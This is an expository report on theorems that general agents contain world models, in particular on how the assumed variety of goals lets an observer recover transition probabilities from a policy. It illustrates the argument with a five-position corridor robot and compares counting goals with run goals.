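# The goal-variety assumption in theorems that general agents need world models

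## What the theorems claim and the terms they use

The goal-variety assumption is a premise in a group of theorems about agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue goals. According to the theorems, if an agent does well on a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour contains an accurate description of how its environment works. Researchers in artificial intelligence call such a description a world model. A chess program has one if it can compute the position that follows from any move.

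Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, have long disagreed about whether capable agents need world models. Model-based methods learn to predict the environment and then plan with the predictions. Model-free methods learn directly which actions lead to reward, which is attractive because a complicated environment can be much harder to predict than to act in. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) argues that general agents cannot avoid the prediction problem. It proves that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract that model from the agent's behaviour. How much the proof implies about real systems depends on the range of goals it assumes.

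### A corridor of five states

A small example can illustrate the definitions. A robot is in a corridor with five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and has two actions, Left and Right. Right moves the robot one position to the right with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Left works the same way in the other direction. Right has no effect at position 5, and Left has none at position 1.

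The corridor is a controlled Markov process, which consists of states (here, the five positions), actions, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s' given s, a) is the chance that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. In the corridor, P(4 given 3, Right) is 0.8 and P(3 given 3, Right) is 0.2. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process has no rewards, so it describes the environment without specifying a goal. The corridor is also communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A trapdoor at position 2 with no way out would break this condition.

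Goals supply the wants. Richens and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and use three of its operators:

- *Now*: the condition holds at the current step. "Now press Right" is such a goal.
- *Next*: the condition holds one step later, as in "Next be at position 4".
- *Eventually*: the condition holds at some point in the future, with no deadline. A robot that keeps pressing Right is certain to achieve "Eventually be at position 5", however often Right fails, provided it sometimes works.

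These basic goals can be combined into sequences, such as "Eventually press Right at position 3, then Next be at position 4". The rules for sequences allow no second try, so if the robot presses Right at position 3 and doesn't immediately move to 4, it fails the whole goal. Its best possible chance of success is therefore exactly 0.8, the probability that pressing Right at position 3 moves it to 4. The difficulty of this goal reflects a transition probability, unlike the difficulty of merely reaching position 5.

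A goal can also offer several sequences as alternatives, and completing any one of them achieves it, as in "either visit 5 and then 1, or visit 1 and then 5". Goal depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, counted along the longest alternative. Goal width is the number of alternatives. This example has depth 2 and width 2. An either-or goal is a special case with two incompatible alternatives, where the agent's first action commits it to one of them. For example, the goal might be either to press Left now and later have Right succeed on the first attempt at position 3, or to press Right now and later have that attempt fail. A robot that wants the better odds presses Left, because the attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. An observer who sees the first press learns which outcome is more likely.

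A goal-conditioned policy is a rule that chooses an action given a goal and the history so far. It needs the history because a robot at position 3 with the goal "visit 5 and then 1" should turn left only if it has already been to 5.

The failure rate, written δ, measures how far a policy's probability of success falls short of the best achievable probability, as a proportion of the latter. If the best achievable probability for some goal is 0.8, a policy with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. The goal with the largest proportional shortfall determines the failure rate for a whole set of goals, so a policy that does perfectly on a thousand goals but always fails at another achievable one has a failure rate of 1.

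In these theorems, a world model is an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. For the corridor, it is a table of 50 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and most of them are zero. If the table lists 0.75 where the true probability is 0.8, that entry has an error of 0.05.

### What Theorem 1 states

The main result of Richens and colleagues, their Theorem 1, applies to a communicating controlled Markov process with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent observes the full state at every step. Its policy is deterministic, so that the same history and goal always produce the same action, and its failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, whatever the width, for some n greater than 1. Given all this, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition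 probability P, with an error that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The estimate requires no access to the agent's internals. The proof puts a series of either-or goals to the policy, each about repeated attempts at one transition, and reads the probability off the point where the first action switches. For the corridor's 0.8 transition, the formula gives these largest possible errors:

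| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. Raising the failure rate δ from 0 to 0.9 increases the error as much as a tenfold cut in depth. The bound therefore still applies to agents that often fail, provided their failure rate has a limit below 1 that holds for every goal. At δ = 1 the denominator is zero and the bound no longer limits the error. For agents that are nearly optimal on deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive an error that shrinks faster with depth, scaling roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

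The factor P(1 − P) makes the bound loosest for transitions near even odds and exact for transitions that are certain or impossible. For rare events, though, the allowed error can exceed the probability of the event. If Right had a 1% chance of throwing the robot back one position, a perfect agent tested to depth 101 could yield a model with an error of up to 0.014, so the model might omit the accident.

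The phrase "every goal of depth up to n" covers a very large set. The corridor has ten state-action pairs, so a sub-goal might specify any of 1,024 sets of pairs and apply any of three operators to it. That makes 3,072 sub-goals and more than nine million sequences of depth 2, though many of these are trivial or equivalent. Any collection of those sequences, joined by "or", is also a goal. The proof uses only a small part of this set. Some restriction on the content of the goals has to remain, however, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step while its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability.

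Richens, Abel and colleagues summarized the result on their conference poster for *General agents need world models* as "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is correct in the sense that the environment's dynamics can be inferred from the policy of any agent that meets the premise. An agent trained by model-free methods could also meet the premise, and its policy would then encode a world model even though nobody intended it to. The result therefore does not require engineers to build a component that makes predictions or to train agents for prediction.

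Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but leave open whether the agent uses that model to plan. They also draw no conclusions about what the agent knows. A huge printed table listing the correct action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's premise. An observer could work out from it that Right succeeds four times in five, although the table itself makes no predictions. Conversely, an agent might have an excellent model but plan badly with it. Its failure rate would then be high, and its behaviour would reveal less about the model than inspecting its internals would.

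The paper's title is *General agents need world models* in the conference record and *General agents contain world models* in the later preprint. "Contain" better describes what the theorem shows, since "need" suggests that the agent consults a world model in order to act.

### Where the demand for variety comes from

The idea that good control requires a model is much older, and its best-known formulation does not involve a variety of goals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It describes a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. The paper defines a successful regulator as one that minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of how widely the outcome varies.

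Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that, in some state of the system, chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response whose outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state of the system. If several responses lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random adds complexity for no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator always picks the same one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They concluded from this that the brain must model its environment.

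A function can be constant, however. Suppose the system's state is the robot's starting position in the corridor, the regulator chooses between "keep pressing Right" and "keep pressing Left", and the outcome is the robot's final position. A regulator that always chooses Right brings the robot to position 5 from any start. Because the outcome never varies and the regulator contains no needless randomness, the regulator counts as a model of the corridor. Yet it ignores where the robot started and would make the same choice if Right worked only one time in a hundred. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) objects more generally that a good regulator may take one value whatever the system does, and that it is not sensible to regard such a regulator as a model. He adds an example from an earlier primer on the theorem, a thermostat that reliably holds a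 room at 350°F. The thermostat regulates well by the definition because its outcome has very low entropy, even though it is useless in practice.

The good regulator theorem has a deeper problem than its loose definition of "model". With one fixed objective, the regulator has no reason to retain information about the system that is irrelevant to that objective. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the theorem by letting the objective vary. The regulator maximises expected utility and receives information in two rounds. It first sees some evidence about the system and stores a summary. A second signal then "chooses the game", meaning that it determines which decision problem the regulator faces. The regulator must act on the summary and the second signal alone.

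Wentworth requires that, for any two pieces of early evidence that justify different beliefs about the system, at least one possible game has a different best strategy under each belief. If this holds, and the regulator plays optimally while storing as little as possible, its summary must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the full set of probabilities that the early evidence justifies. The summary has to distinguish pieces of evidence that justify different beliefs, because they lead to different best strategies in some game. A minimal summary does not distinguish pieces that justify the same belief, because the best strategy is the same for both.

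Suppose the robot in the corridor watches a hundred attempts at Right, may keep only a short note, and learns its goal afterwards. If the only possible goal is "Eventually be at position 5", the note can be blank, but if the goal might be any wager, at any odds, on how many of the next attempts will succeed, the note has to record how many of the hundred succeeded.

Wentworth assumes perfect play and a penalty on memory use, and his conclusion is about what the regulator stores. In Theorem 1, Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate and place no limit on memory, but their conclusion is only about the policy. Both results derive the model from objectives that the agent might have to serve, and both conclusions fail if those objectives never distinguish one environment from another.

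Variety can also come from the environment while the objective stays fixed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that must keep making good decisions, such as classifications, after the process that generates its data changes. These changes are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention alters one variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, for example by setting it to a constant or shifting it by a set amount. A mixture applies several local interventions with given probabilities.

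They prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all such mixtures determine the causal structure of the environment and its probabilities, at least for the variables that influence the agent's payoff. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. If the policies are only nearly optimal, the recovered causal model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret (the shortfall in expected payoff) when the regret is small. The proof resembles the one for goals. It varies the mixture until the optimal decision switches, and the switching points determine the probabilities.

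This theorem does not cover the corridor robot because it excludes tasks in which the decision affects the payoff by changing the state of the environment, as pressing Right does. It also holds the agent's objective constant, so the 2024 and 2025 results cover different kinds of generality. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the corridor has a lamp and a bell that always change at the same step. The robot needs only the probability of each joint change to pursue any goal about them. If someone cuts the lamp's wire, the robot must also know whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp, and the transition probabilities generally do not settle that.

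The 2025 theorem assumes a goal family, which is a set of goals on which the agent performs well. Trained goals are those the agent saw while it learned, and mastered goals are those on which it has a low failure rate. Theorem 1 concerns only mastered goals, whether or not the agent trained on them. Laboratories choose the trained goals, usually for reasons unrelated to transition probabilities. For example, a robot that has practised reaching each of the five positions has never had to bet on whether Right will work. Whether the theorem applies to real agents therefore depends on whether they master a rich enough family of goals, with or without training on them.

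## The goals the proof relies on

The proof of Theorem 1 uses only a small subset of the goals the theorem covers, and Richens and colleagues think other small subsets would probably also work. Each goal in their subset is a bet on how often one action will have a particular outcome.

### A bet on twenty attempts

Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery at position 3, so that Right moves the robot from 3 to 4 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. An observer who does not know this number wants to infer it from the robot's choices. The robot is at position 1, and the observer gives it a goal with two branches:

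- Press Right now. Then, in 20 presses of Right at position 3, move to position 4 at most 5 times.
- Press Left now. Then, in 20 presses of Right at position 3, move to position 4 more than 5 times.

The opening press only selects a branch. Because the robot is at position 1, it does not count as one of the 20 attempts. In either branch, the robot must then go to position 3, press Right, come back, and repeat until it has made 20 attempts. It cannot influence how an attempt turns out, so its only real decision is which branch to bet on.

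The proof uses goals of the following form for any state s, action a and outcome s'. The agent must either take a first and then see s' at most k times in m attempts at a in s, or take some other action b first and then see s' more than k times in those m attempts. The first action is one sub-goal, and each attempt adds two more, one for reaching s and taking a, and one for the outcome. A goal with m attempts therefore has depth 2m + 1, which is 41 for 20 attempts. This report calls these counting goals because the first action commits the agent to a count of either at most k or more than k.

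### Why the odds depend on one number

The robot's best chance of winning either branch depends only on the probability 0.3, because returning to position 3 doesn't lower that chance. In a finite communicating environment, every state has some action that might bring the agent a step closer to its target. If that action fails, the agent can try again from wherever it ends up. The goals have no deadline, so the agent eventually arrives with probability 1.

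No strategy gives the robot a better chance of success than walking back and trying again. Richens and colleagues prove this by imagining an extra button that returns the robot to position 3 at once. Adding an option cannot lower the best achievable chance of success. With the button, the only remaining uncertainty is in the 20 attempts, so the best chance is easy to calculate. The robot without the button achieves the same chance by walking back, so that is its best chance too.

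Any particular order of 6 moves and 14 failures has probability 0.3⁶ × 0.7¹⁴. Only one order can occur, so the probabilities of different orders add, and the number of successful moves, X, follows the binomial distribution. The table gives the odds near the middle of the distribution. The last column is the proportion of the best achievable chance that the robot loses by pressing the wrong button.

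| k | Right first: X at most k | Left first: X more than k | Better press | Shortfall from the other press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.762 | Left | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.584 | Left | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.608 | 0.392 | Right | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.772 | 0.228 | Right | 0.71 |

A perfect robot presses Left for every k up to 5 and Right from 6 onwards. The switch occurs at the median of X, the value that splits the distribution into halves. The median of a binomial distribution is within one of its mean, which is m times the transition probability. Dividing the switching point by m therefore gives the transition probability to within 1/m. Here the estimate is 6/20, or exactly 0.3, although a switch at 6 is consistent with any probability between about 0.279 and 0.328.

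### Agents that make mistakes

An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two branches have similar odds. The failure rate δ limits how wrong it can be. If the robot presses Right at threshold k, its chance of success can be no higher than P(X ≤ k). A robot with a failure rate of at most δ can therefore press Right only if

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k),

and it can press Left only if the same inequality holds with the two sides exchanged. The observer looks for a threshold k* at which the robot presses Right, having pressed Left at k* − 1. Because the two probabilities at any threshold add up to 1, those two presses together imply that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this fraction is one half, which makes k* a median. For δ = 0.5 it is one third.

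In the example, a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 must press Left at 4 and Right at 7, because the wrong press would make its chance of success 69% or 71% lower than the best possible. It can press either at 5 and 6, so it may first press Right at 5, 6 or 7. The observer's estimate is then 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, respectively. A robot with a failure rate of 0.28 must first press Right at 6.

The general bound comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. It places k* within √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of mp, where p is the transition probability. Dividing by m bounds the error in the estimate, and replacing m by (n − 1)/2, where n is the goal depth, gives the formula in Theorem 1. For the robot with a failure rate of 0.5, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.145. The largest possible error in this example is 0.05.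 The bound is looser because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, not only the binomial.

For nearly optimal agents, the proof replaces Chebyshev's inequality with a normal approximation to the binomial. The cut-off (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is then about δ/4 below one half. Near the median, each step in k raises the cumulative probability by roughly 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of X, so a shift of δ/4 in probability moves the switch by an amount proportional to δσ. Since σ grows as √m, dividing this amount by m gives the δ/√n term in the faster bound. The 1/n term arises because k is a whole number.

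Rounding to whole numbers also makes the model miss rare events. With 20 attempts, a perfect robot presses Right even at k = 0 if the chance of no successes is at least one half. This happens whenever p is below about 0.034, and the observer then records p as zero. An accident with a 1% chance, such as Right throwing the robot back, has a 0.605 probability of never happening in 50 attempts, so the model built from a perfect robot's choices at depth 101 leaves it out. The model includes the accident only with 69 or more attempts, which requires a depth of at least 139.

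Richens and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1, which raises k until the agent first takes action a. It returns (k* − ½)/m, which is 0.275 in the example, rather than k*/m. Both estimates fall within the guarantee, but 0.275 is slightly off, since a perfect agent facing that probability would have switched at 5. They also note that a binary search over k saves time. This works even if an imperfect agent switches back and forth several times near the median, because the inequalities require only two neighbouring thresholds with different presses.

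*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent bet on either exactly r occurrences or exactly r + 1 over the same attempts. This gives an error of order 1/n plus a term of order δ that does not shrink as the goals get deeper.

### Why the observer reads only the first action

The observer in this proof needs to see only the robot's first press, not the 20 attempts. That press determines which branch the robot can still win, which limits its chance of success. If the limit is too low, no later skill can bring the robot back within its allowed failure rate. The robot's later actions give the observer no further information, because a competent robot makes the same 20 attempts under either branch and the corridor determines their outcomes.

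Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that a policy can be optimal on these goals even if it moves at random after its first action. A robot moving at random eventually reaches position 3 and presses Right there, and each such press succeeds with probability 0.3 however long the walk took. Only the first action requires reasoning, which makes it possible to extend the theorem to agents that cannot observe the full state. The goals therefore test hardly any of the skills usually associated with a capable robot, such as finding a short route. If each goal had a time limit, the robot's ability to return quickly would affect the odds, and the switch would no longer depend on p alone.

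In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) calls the two opening actions, L and R, markers and uses them only to pick a branch. He describes the goal as a one-shot bet on whether an outcome happens rarely or often.

Because the observer reads only the first action, the premise of Theorem 1 is also stronger than the observer needs. A robot that made the better opening press at every threshold and then stood still would fail every goal, giving it a failure rate of 1, but its opening presses would still reveal the transition probability to within 1/m. The low failure rate in the theorem guarantees that the opening presses are sensible, but other conditions could guarantee this too.

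### Agents that choose at random

Theorem 1 covers only deterministic policies, but many reinforcement-learning methods train policies that give each action a probability. Cifuentes extends the proof to these randomised policies, using the same counting goals. The observer now needs the probability of each opening press, and might find it by giving the robot the same goal many times. The observer then takes the estimate from the last threshold at which the robot is at least as likely to press Left as Right.

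The extension to randomised robots requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that tosses a fair coin for its opening press has a failure rate of at most 0.5 on every counting goal. The probabilities of the two branches add up to 1, so the coin-tosser succeeds exactly half the time (assuming that it then carries out the attempts), and the best achievable chance of success is at most 1. Its choices reveal nothing, because it behaves identically at every threshold. A deterministic robot must commit to one branch. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, it must avoid any branch less than a tenth as likely as the alternative, so Theorem 1 remains informative at failure rates where the randomised version does not.

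With m attempts, Cifuentes's bound on the error is

√(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. For p = 0.3, 20 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is 0.23, compared with 0.11 for a deterministic agent. A deterministic robot with that failure rate has to switch buttons at exactly k = 6. A randomised one can press Right up to 69% of the time at k = 5, where Left is better, and can also favour the wrong button at k = 6. Randomising therefore lets the robot achieve the same failure rate with a less precise estimate of the median.

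Nayebi uses a different estimate for randomised policies. For each threshold he takes the probability that the agent bets on "more than k", then adds these probabilities up, subtracts one half and divides by m. A perfect robot bets on "more than k" at the six thresholds from 0 to 5, so the total is 6 and the estimate is 0.275, the same as Algorithm 1's. A robot that instead bets on each branch in proportion to its probability presses Left 58% of the time at k = 5. Its total is the sum of P(X > k) over all thresholds, which equals the mean of X. This is also 6, so the estimate does not change. Because the total uses every threshold, no single choice determines the estimate, which is useful when an agent performs well only on average.

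### What the goals cost to write down

The temporal logic that Richens and colleagues use for goals has no way to count, so a formal goal involving "at most 5 times in 20" has to list every order in which the successes and failures could occur. Twenty attempts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible orders. With k = 5, the "at most" branch lists 21,700 of them and the "more than" branch lists the rest. Changing the threshold moves some orders from one branch to the other but leaves the total the same, so every such goal has a width above a million. Each alternative contains 41 sub-goals, so one goal written out in full contains about 43 million sub-goals.

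That length comes more from the language than from the difficulty of the task. Nayebi defines the same event in a few lines by numbering the attempts and comparing the number of successes with k. The goal would take one sentence to give to an agent that accepts English instructions. Still, a guarantee for agents that handle only narrow goals cannot rely on goals this wide, even if their content is simple.

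The number of goals is more manageable. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 triples of state, action and next state. Each triple needs its own goals, because a bet on one transition doesn't reveal the probability of another. (Probabilities for the same state and action add up to 1, so the observer can skip one next state in 20.) With 20 attempts, each triple has 20 thresholds at which the answer is not obvious, for a total of 40,000 goals. This agrees with Nayebi's count, which grows as n|A||S|², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A binary search needs at most five goals per triple, or 10,000 in total. The corridor has 50 triples and needs at most 250 goals.

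### Two alternatives instead of a million

Richens and colleagues give a second procedure, Algorithm 2, which uses run goals. These have only two alternatives, based on unbroken runs instead of counts. One requires the outcome s' to occur on each of the first r attempts, and the other requires s' not to occur on any of the first m attempts. As before, the agent's first action commits it to one of the two.

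The observer first asks the robot to bet on either one success or one failure. On the slippery floor a perfect robot bets on the failure, which shows that p is below one half. The observer then offers a choice between 20 failures in a row and one success, and adds one success at a time to the second option. Twenty failures in a row have probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.00080. Five successes in a row have probability 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, so the robot bets on the successes. Six have probability 0.3⁶, or 0.00073, so it switches to the failures.

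The switch between 5 and 6 means that p⁵ is at least (1 − p)²⁰ and p⁶ is at most (1 − p)²⁰, so p is between about 0.276 and 0.302. Algorithm 2 uses the midpoint, 5.5, as the exponent and solves p^5.5 = (1 − p)²⁰, which gives 0.289. If p had been above one half, the observer would have fixed the run of successes and lengthened the run of failures. Richens and colleagues used Algorithm 2 in their experiment because it is simpler to implement than Algorithm 1, although they describe its error bounds as weaker.

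For a deterministic agent that is optimal on goals of this type with width 2, Cifuentes proves an error bound that shrinks as log n/n, which looks better than the 1/√n of Theorem 1. The two runs are equally likely when r/m equals log(1 − p)/log p, a ratio that rises with p. Increasing r one step at a time locates this ratio to within 1/m. Converting the ratio back into a probability magnifies the error, most of all when p is small, which produces the log n factor.

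The improvement in rate is over the version of Theorem 1 that holds for every failure rate below 1, which gives 1/√n. For a perfect agent, counting goals already give an error of at most 1/m, which is slightly better than log n/n. Cifuentes's explicit bound is also loose at modest depths. With 20 attempts the bound is 0.30, although the range found above is only 0.026 wide. For p = 0.3, it drops below Theorem 1's bound for a perfect agent only after about 900 attempts.

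Run goals have the largest advantage over counting goals when the agent's failure rate is fixed. On a counting goal with many attempts, the odds change slowly from one threshold to the next, so the number of thresholds at which an imperfect agent may go wrong grows as √m. On a run goal, each additional success multiplies the odds by p, however long the run is. For p = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.5, the robot's error in placing the switch on run goals is less than one step. With 200 attempts, it can switch anywhere from 57 to 63 on counting goals, while on run goals it switches to the failures at a run of either 59 or 60 successes.

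Cifuentes proves the log n/n rate for failure rates below one half and says he assumes this limit only to simplify the proof. The proof also needs deeper goals for imperfect agents. After the opening bet of one success against one failure, the observer knows only that p is at most two thirds, so the run of successes may have to be up to three times as long as the run of failures. A comparison against m failures then needs depth 6m + 1.

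The restriction to two alternatives shrinks the family of goals the agent must master. Without the restriction, any collection of sequences counts as a goal, and by Cifuentes's count the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2^(n|S||A|). With two alternatives, it grows singly exponentially, like 2^(2n|S||A|). For the corridor at depth 41, that is still about 10²⁴⁷ goals, far too many to train or test on exhaustively. As with the counting goals, though, the proof uses only a small part of the family, roughly one goal for each length of run and each transition.

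### Easy to achieve or easy to state

Counting goals and run goals reveal the same probability, but they require very different things of the agent. The table compares them at the point where a perfect agent switches, for p = 0.3 and 20 attempts.

| | Counting goal, k = 6 | Run goal, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives in the goal | 1,048,576 | 2 |
| Goal depth | 41 | 41 |
| Best chance of success on each branch | 0.608 and 0.392 | 0.00073 and 0.00080 |
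| Range for p after a perfect agent's switch | 0.279 to 0.328 | 0.276 to 0.302 |
| Values of p that the observer records as zero | Below 0.034 | Below 0.106 |

An agent can always achieve a counting goal at least half the time, because one of the two branches has a probability of at least 0.5. Run goals are short to state, but an agent almost never achieves them, and its chances fall sharply as the runs get longer. With 100 failures instead of 20, the best achievable chance at the switch is about 3 in 10¹⁶. Greater precision requires longer runs, so the agent will practically never achieve the goals that give the most accurate estimates of p.

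Run goals also make rare events harder to detect. An observer using 20 attempts compares a single success with 20 failures in a row, and a perfect agent prefers the failures whenever p is below 0.106. Detecting a 1% accident would take a run of 459 failures, at depth 919, compared with depth 139 for counting goals.

These tiny chances of success would make it hard to verify that an agent meets the premise. Suppose a researcher made the robot play each branch many times and compared the success rates. Showing which branch is better would usually take about 40 plays of each at k = 6 on the counting goal, but about 1.2 million at r = 6 on the run goal. An agent that learned only from whether it achieved the goal would have the same difficulty, since it would hardly ever succeed on either branch.

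Theorem 1 and Cifuentes's result give run goals the same weight as any others because the failure rate is a proportion of the best achievable chance. With 20 attempts, a robot that bets on six successes instead of 20 failures has a chance 9% below the best achievable, but the absolute difference is only 0.00007. With 100 attempts, a robot that ignored run goals entirely would have a failure rate of 1, yet its overall number of successes would be indistinguishable from a perfect agent's.

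## Which goals reveal an environment's dynamics and which do not

Counting goals and run goals reveal a transition probability because which opening press is better depends on it. For many other goals, the chance of success depends on a transition probability, but the robot's choices don't reveal it. For example, the robot's best chance of achieving "Eventually press Right at position 3, then Next be at position 4" is p, the probability that Right works at position 3. Whatever p is, the robot should go to position 3 and press Right, so an observer who sees only its choices learns nothing about p.

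A goal is informative only if the best choice changes when a transition probability changes. For a family of goals, suppose an observer knows the states, the actions, the goals, and that the policy's failure rate on the family is at most δ. The observer can rule out only the environments in which that policy's failure rate would exceed δ. If some probability takes every value between 0 and 1 across the remaining environments, the policy gives no information about that probability.

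### Goals that allow unlimited retries

Suppose every sub-goal uses the operator Eventually, as in "visit 5, then press Left at 2, then visit 4". The robot can achieve all such goals without knowing anything about the corridor, by ignoring the goal and cycling through its actions separately at each position. At position 3, for example, it presses Right on its first visit, Left on its second, Right on its third, and so on.

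This works in every finite communicating environment. The robot moves forever among finitely many states, so it visits at least one of them infinitely often. It takes every action there infinitely often, so with probability 1 every possible outcome of those actions also occurs infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to each state the robot reaches in this way. Because some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, the robot takes every action in every state infinitely often, and so it eventually achieves whatever sub-goal comes next.

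The rotating robot thus has a failure rate of 0 on Eventually goals of any depth and width, and its policy is deterministic, as Theorem 1 requires. Since this one policy is optimal in every environment, we can infer nothing about an environment from it. Cifuentes's randomly moving policy succeeds for a similar reason, and he notes that adding a time penalty might make his theorem false.

The goals in Theorem 1 avoid this problem because a robot that misses a Next sub-goal gets no second try. The more familiar formula for "Eventually press Right at position 3 and then be at position 4" is true if the robot succeeds at any point, however often it failed before. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reject that formula because they want an agent that misses a sub-goal to fail the whole sequence. Their choice also matters for the proof, because under the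 familiar formula the rotating robot would achieve this goal with probability 1 for every p above zero.

### Goals that never mention actions

An agent can irreversibly fail a goal about states alone, such as "Eventually be at position 3, then Next be at position 4", but such goals cannot guarantee any estimate of a transition probability. Suppose a robot in a corridor has two buttons, and whichever it presses, it moves right with probability p and left with probability 1 − p, staying put if an end of the corridor blocks its way. Its presses don't affect where it goes, so every policy has the same chance of achieving a goal about positions, making every policy optimal whatever p is.

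This is true for every p between 0 and 1, so an observer cannot rule out any of these corridors from any policy. The corridors all meet the conditions of Theorem 1, so no procedure that uses only goals about states can give a bounded estimate that holds in every environment the theorem covers.

Such goals can still give partial information in environments where the actions differ. Cifuentes describes a corridor of five positions in which an outward press at either end leads back to the middle. The robot starts in the middle and has to reach either end and then be in the middle one step later. If it always presses the same button, Left or Right, it succeeds with the probability that the button works. One of these two policies is optimal, so the direction a perfect robot takes shows which button is more reliable, but not how reliable either one is.

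Goals that name actions avoid the problem of identical buttons. In a counting goal, the first button the robot presses selects a branch of the goal, so the choice of button matters even if it makes no difference to the robot's movement. The robot must still press the button for the likelier branch.

### Goals about the next step

The formula in Richens and colleagues' Theorem 1 divides by zero when the goal depth is 1, so it gives no bound for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Their Theorem 2 shows that such agents need no world model, so the missing bound is not a weakness of Theorem 1. If an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "Next be in this set of states", including goals that offer several such sets as alternatives, no procedure can extract a bound on any transition probability from its policy, apart from the trivial one that the error is at most 1.

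The proof first merges each goal's alternatives into a single set of target states, since "Next be at 2 or Next be at 4" means the same as "Next be at 2 or 4". The best action is the one most likely to land in that set. An optimal policy is then a table of the best action for each current state and target set, which has 5 × 32 = 160 entries for the corridor. But if all actions have the same effects, every such table is optimal whatever the shared probabilities are, so no table rules out any value of any transition probability.

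A policy of this kind shows how the actions compare, but not how likely each is to succeed. If the robot at position 3 presses Right when its target is position 4, Right is at least as likely as Left to take it there. Right might work 80% or 1% of the time, provided Left does no better. Richens and colleagues observe, less formally, that a one-step agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed.

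Adding an "or" to a one-step goal doesn't make it a bet, because the robot never has to declare which outcome it expects. The goal "Next be at 4 or Next not be at 4" always comes true. For it to be a bet, each alternative would have to begin with its own press, as in a run goal.

### Reaching a position quickly

If the robot must reach a position within a fixed number of steps, it can fail even without a special rule about retries, and its chance of success can depend heavily on the transition probability. For example, starting from position 3 with three steps available, it reaches position 5 with probability 0.896 if Right works 80% of the time, and with probability 0.216 if Right works 30% of the time.

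However, the robot's best choice is always to move towards the target. The corridor has only one route between any two positions, so a step in the wrong direction can never help. This is true for every target, every deadline and every success rate above zero, even if Left and Right have different success rates. To reach every position from every other as quickly as possible, the robot needs to know which way each button moves it but not how often the button works. Someone could estimate p by measuring how often the robot met its deadlines, but that estimate would come from the corridor's behaviour, not from the policy. An agent's value estimates, which predict its success, could also reveal p even though its choices don't.

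The family becomes informative if the robot has to choose between routes. Suppose a door connects position 5 to position 1, turning the corridor into a loop. To get from 3 to 1, the robot can make two moves left or three moves right. If Left works with probability q and Right with probability p, the routes take 2/q and 3/p steps on average, so Left is faster when q/p is greater than 2/3. For other targets, the faster route changes at q/p ratios of 1/4, 3/2 and 4.

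The choices of a robot that always takes the faster route therefore narrow q/p to one of five ranges. They reveal nothing about the size of p or q individually, because halving both doubles every average time and leaves every choice unchanged. The goals in this family still never mention actions, so they give no guarantee for environments in general, but an observer who knows the layout of the loop can use them to narrow down q/p.

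### Goals about what the agent observes

In many environments the agent observes the state only partly. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents, and his result depends on whether the goals describe observations or the underlying states.

The clearest case of goals that do not reveal the dynamics is an environment in which every state produces the same observation. Suppose the robot's only reading, at every position in the corridor, is "dark". If its goals concern only readings and presses, success depends only on what it presses, since the readings never vary, and the robot can be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover when observations distinguish some states but not others.

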